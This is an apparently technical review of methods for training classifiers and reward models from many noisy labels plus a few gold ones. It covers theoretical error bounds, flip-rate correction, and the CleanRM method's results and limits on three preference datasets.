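The number of gold labels needed depends on how divided they are. If the gold label is certain and the same throughout a group, one is enough. At posteriors of 0.51 and 0.49, about 15,000 are needed, but a mistake there has an excess risk of only 0.02. Fewer are needed if the developer can justify the assumption that one length bias affects all 100 groups in the same way, because gold labels from every group then help to estimate it.

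### A few gold labels and many noisy ones

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, work out the best achievable error when a learner has both kinds of label. One of their motivating cases is crowdsourcing, with many answers from the public and a few from experts. They assume that the noisy majority is right on every example, and that

|η̃ − ½| ≥ C|η − ½|^γ,

where C is a constant. The exponent γ describes how quickly the annotators' signal fades on close calls. With a constant flip rate, γ is 1. If annotators come closer to guessing as the gold labels become more evenly divided, γ can be 2.

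Let n_P be the number of noisy labels, n_Q the number of gold labels, d the number of features, β the smoothness of the clean posterior and α the exponent in the margin condition. Up to constants, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is

(n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The first term in the brackets converts the number of noisy labels into an equivalent number of gold labels. With γ = 1, the two numbers are the same up to a constant factor. With γ = 2, β = 1 and d = 4, the exponent is 0.75, so 100,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 5,600 gold ones. Adding 1,000 gold labels to the 100,000 noisy ones would then lower the error by only about 5% if α = 1.

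Gold labels seem to offer little advantage in this analysis because it assumes that the noisy majority is always right. Under that assumption, there is no noise floor, and a gold label is only a somewhat better data point than a noisy one. The analysis therefore excludes the problem gold labels are best suited to solve, which is a majority that is wrong. Cai and Wei justify the assumption by saying that workers' answers should be no worse than random guesses, but this may not hold for annotators who share a bias.

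*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, a 2026 paper by Zhu, Zhang and Ren, drops this assumption. It requires only that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below one. The developer has n noisy labels and a much smaller set of n₀ audited examples, each with both a noisy and a gold label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate η̃ from the large noisy set.
2. Estimate ρ₊ and ρ₋ from the audited set, by checking how often the two labels differ when the gold label is positive and when it is negative.
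3. Move the threshold for a positive label from ½ to ½ − (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, which gives 37.5% for the annotators who like long answers. Relabel every example whose estimated η̃ is clearly above or below its threshold.
4. For the remaining borderline examples, either ask experts or draw labels at random from the estimated clean posterior, with a fresh draw for each pass of training.

If the flip rates are constants, the audited set only has to pin down two numbers. With α = 1 and random labels for borderline cases, its contribution to the bound on excess risk falls as 1/n₀, so doubling the audited set halves it. If the flip rates vary between examples, the audited set has to reveal two whole functions. Its contribution then falls, apart from logarithmic factors, as

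n₀^(−2p/((2p+k)(d+1))),

where p is the smoothness of these functions and k measures their complexity. With p = 1, k = 1 and d = 4, the exponent is 2/15, and halving this term takes about 180 times as many audited examples. More noisy labels don't reduce it. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer gold labels, but the need for some in every region is real: an audit of appointment requests says nothing about how annotators judge reassurance.

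Asking experts about the borderline examples removes this limit. The bound then has the same order as if all n labels were gold, and the share of examples that experts have to label tends to zero as both datasets grow. Experts may still have to label many examples, such as 5,000 if 5% of 100,000 pairs are borderline.

### CleanRM

CleanRM, published by Pan and colleagues in October 2026, applies the same idea to reward models with a two-stage method. It uses yes-or-no labels on single answers, such as a user's like. Here ρ₊ is the chance that a good answer gets a "no", and ρ₋ is the chance that a bad answer gets a "yes".

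In the first stage, a small network estimates two flip rates, ρ₊ and ρ₋, for each answer. The method then converts each recorded label y, which is 1 or 0, into a recovered label (y − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). If ρ₊ is 0.3 and ρ₋ is 0.05, a recorded 1 becomes 1.46 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.08. Over many labels, these values average to the clean posterior. Training adjusts the estimated rates until the recovered labels match the gold ones as closely as possible. The match is measured by optimal transport, which pairs the two sets in the way that minimizes a combination of the difference in labels and the distance between the answers' embeddings. In the second stage, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues.

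Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates converge to the true ones under an assumption they call local true preference identifiability. The method must compare each answer only with very similar ones, and those neighbours must include both truly good and truly bad answers. This condition is hard to meet with few gold labels. It can also fail where the gold label is clear-cut, because every close neighbour of a plainly correct answer may be correct too.

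The proof also assumes that the recovered labels average 1 among truly good answers and 0 among truly bad ones. The noisy data can't confirm this, because they don't show which answers are truly good. Without this assumption, knowing η and η̃ exactly would not determine both flip rates. For example, η = 0.6 and η̃ = 0.44 fit flip rates of 0.3 and 0.05, but also 0.27 and 0. Training doesn't need to distinguish between these pairs, because the average corrected loss depends on the estimated rates only through the clean posterior they imply, and both pairs imply 0.6.

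The experiments used three datasets. In HelpSteer, people rated how helpful answers were; in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave the scores; and PKU-SafeRLHF contains grades for the severity of harmful content. Pan and colleagues turned these ratings into yes-or-no labels, which they treated as gold. They set aside 5% of the training labels as the clean sample, which for HelpSteer is fewer than 2,000 answers. They flipped some of the remaining training labels, with probabilities that depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels. They did not change the test labels.

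They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average label.

| Method | Uses gold labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM was the best of the twelve methods that don't use gold labels, and TrainRef was the best of the eight other methods that do. CleanRM beat both on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it also did best with four other language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, and a judge model rated its replies to a set of harmful requests. It rated 79% of the replies as safe with CleanRM, 75% with TrainRef, 73% with SelectiveRM and 67% with plain training.

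On HelpSteer, seven of the eight rival methods that used gold labels scored below SelectiveRM, which used none. Most of those methods use the gold labels to reweight or relabel the noisy examples. How a method uses a small set of gold labels seems to matter as much as having them.

A few hundred gold labels may help a lot when the noise is mild. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of extra gold labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean sample. With a fifth of the sample, or 1% of the training data, R² stayed above 0.47 even at a flip rate of 20%. However, that test used equal flip rates in both directions, which leaves the majority label unchanged.

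Pan and colleagues don't report a model trained on the clean sample alone, so we can't tell how much the noisy labels contributed to CleanRM's score. They also don't report one trained on all the original labels, which would show how much damage from the noise remained. Their noise depends on a similar network's predictions, which may make it easier for a network to learn than human bias. CleanRM did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of the three datasets.

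They leave comparisons between two answers to future work. The corrected loss also works for comparisons, as robust DPO shows for a single flip rate. A version with two flip rates per pair would have to swap them whenever the answers switch order. Finding gold comparisons for every kind of disagreement is harder, because each pair involves two answers and so pairs can differ in many more ways than single answers can.

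### Why these gains are compatible with ERM's optimality

Plain training (ERM) came last on all three datasets, which is consistent with the theorem that ERM is optimal without gold labels. CleanRM uses gold labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. SelectiveRM uses none, but the theorem covers only the worst case, so another method can do far better on noise that fits its assumptions. SelectiveRM's assumptions fit flips that contradict the labels on similar answers, but not a pattern of errors that looks like a genuine preference.

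The score also measures something different from the theorem, which bounds how often a model picks the wrong label. R² falls with every gap between a predicted probability and the gold label. The published figures imply that about nine in ten HelpSteer test labels are the same. Suppose that 90% of answers are good, the gold labels are certain, and annotators flip 30% of them at random. With unlimited data, plain training predicts 0.7 for every good answer and 0.3 for every bad one. It makes no classification errors and ranks every good answer above every bad one. But each prediction is off by 0.3, so the mean squared error is 0.09, the same as from always predicting the average, and R² is zero. At a flip rate of 35%, R² would be −0.36 with the ranking still perfect.

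One of Pan and colleagues' tests suggests that this matters. They replaced CleanRM's estimates with a single flip rate for all answers and both directions. With enough data and a flexible model, such a correction stretches the predicted probabilities but never moves a probability across one half, so it can't correct cases where the majority label is wrong. It still raised R² from −0.187 to 0.100 on HelpSteer, more than half of CleanRM's gain there. It achieved 40% of CleanRM's gain on UltraFeedback and 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rest came from estimating the rates for each answer, and some of that may reflect corrected majorities. Pan and colleagues don't report the classification or ranking errors that would show how much.
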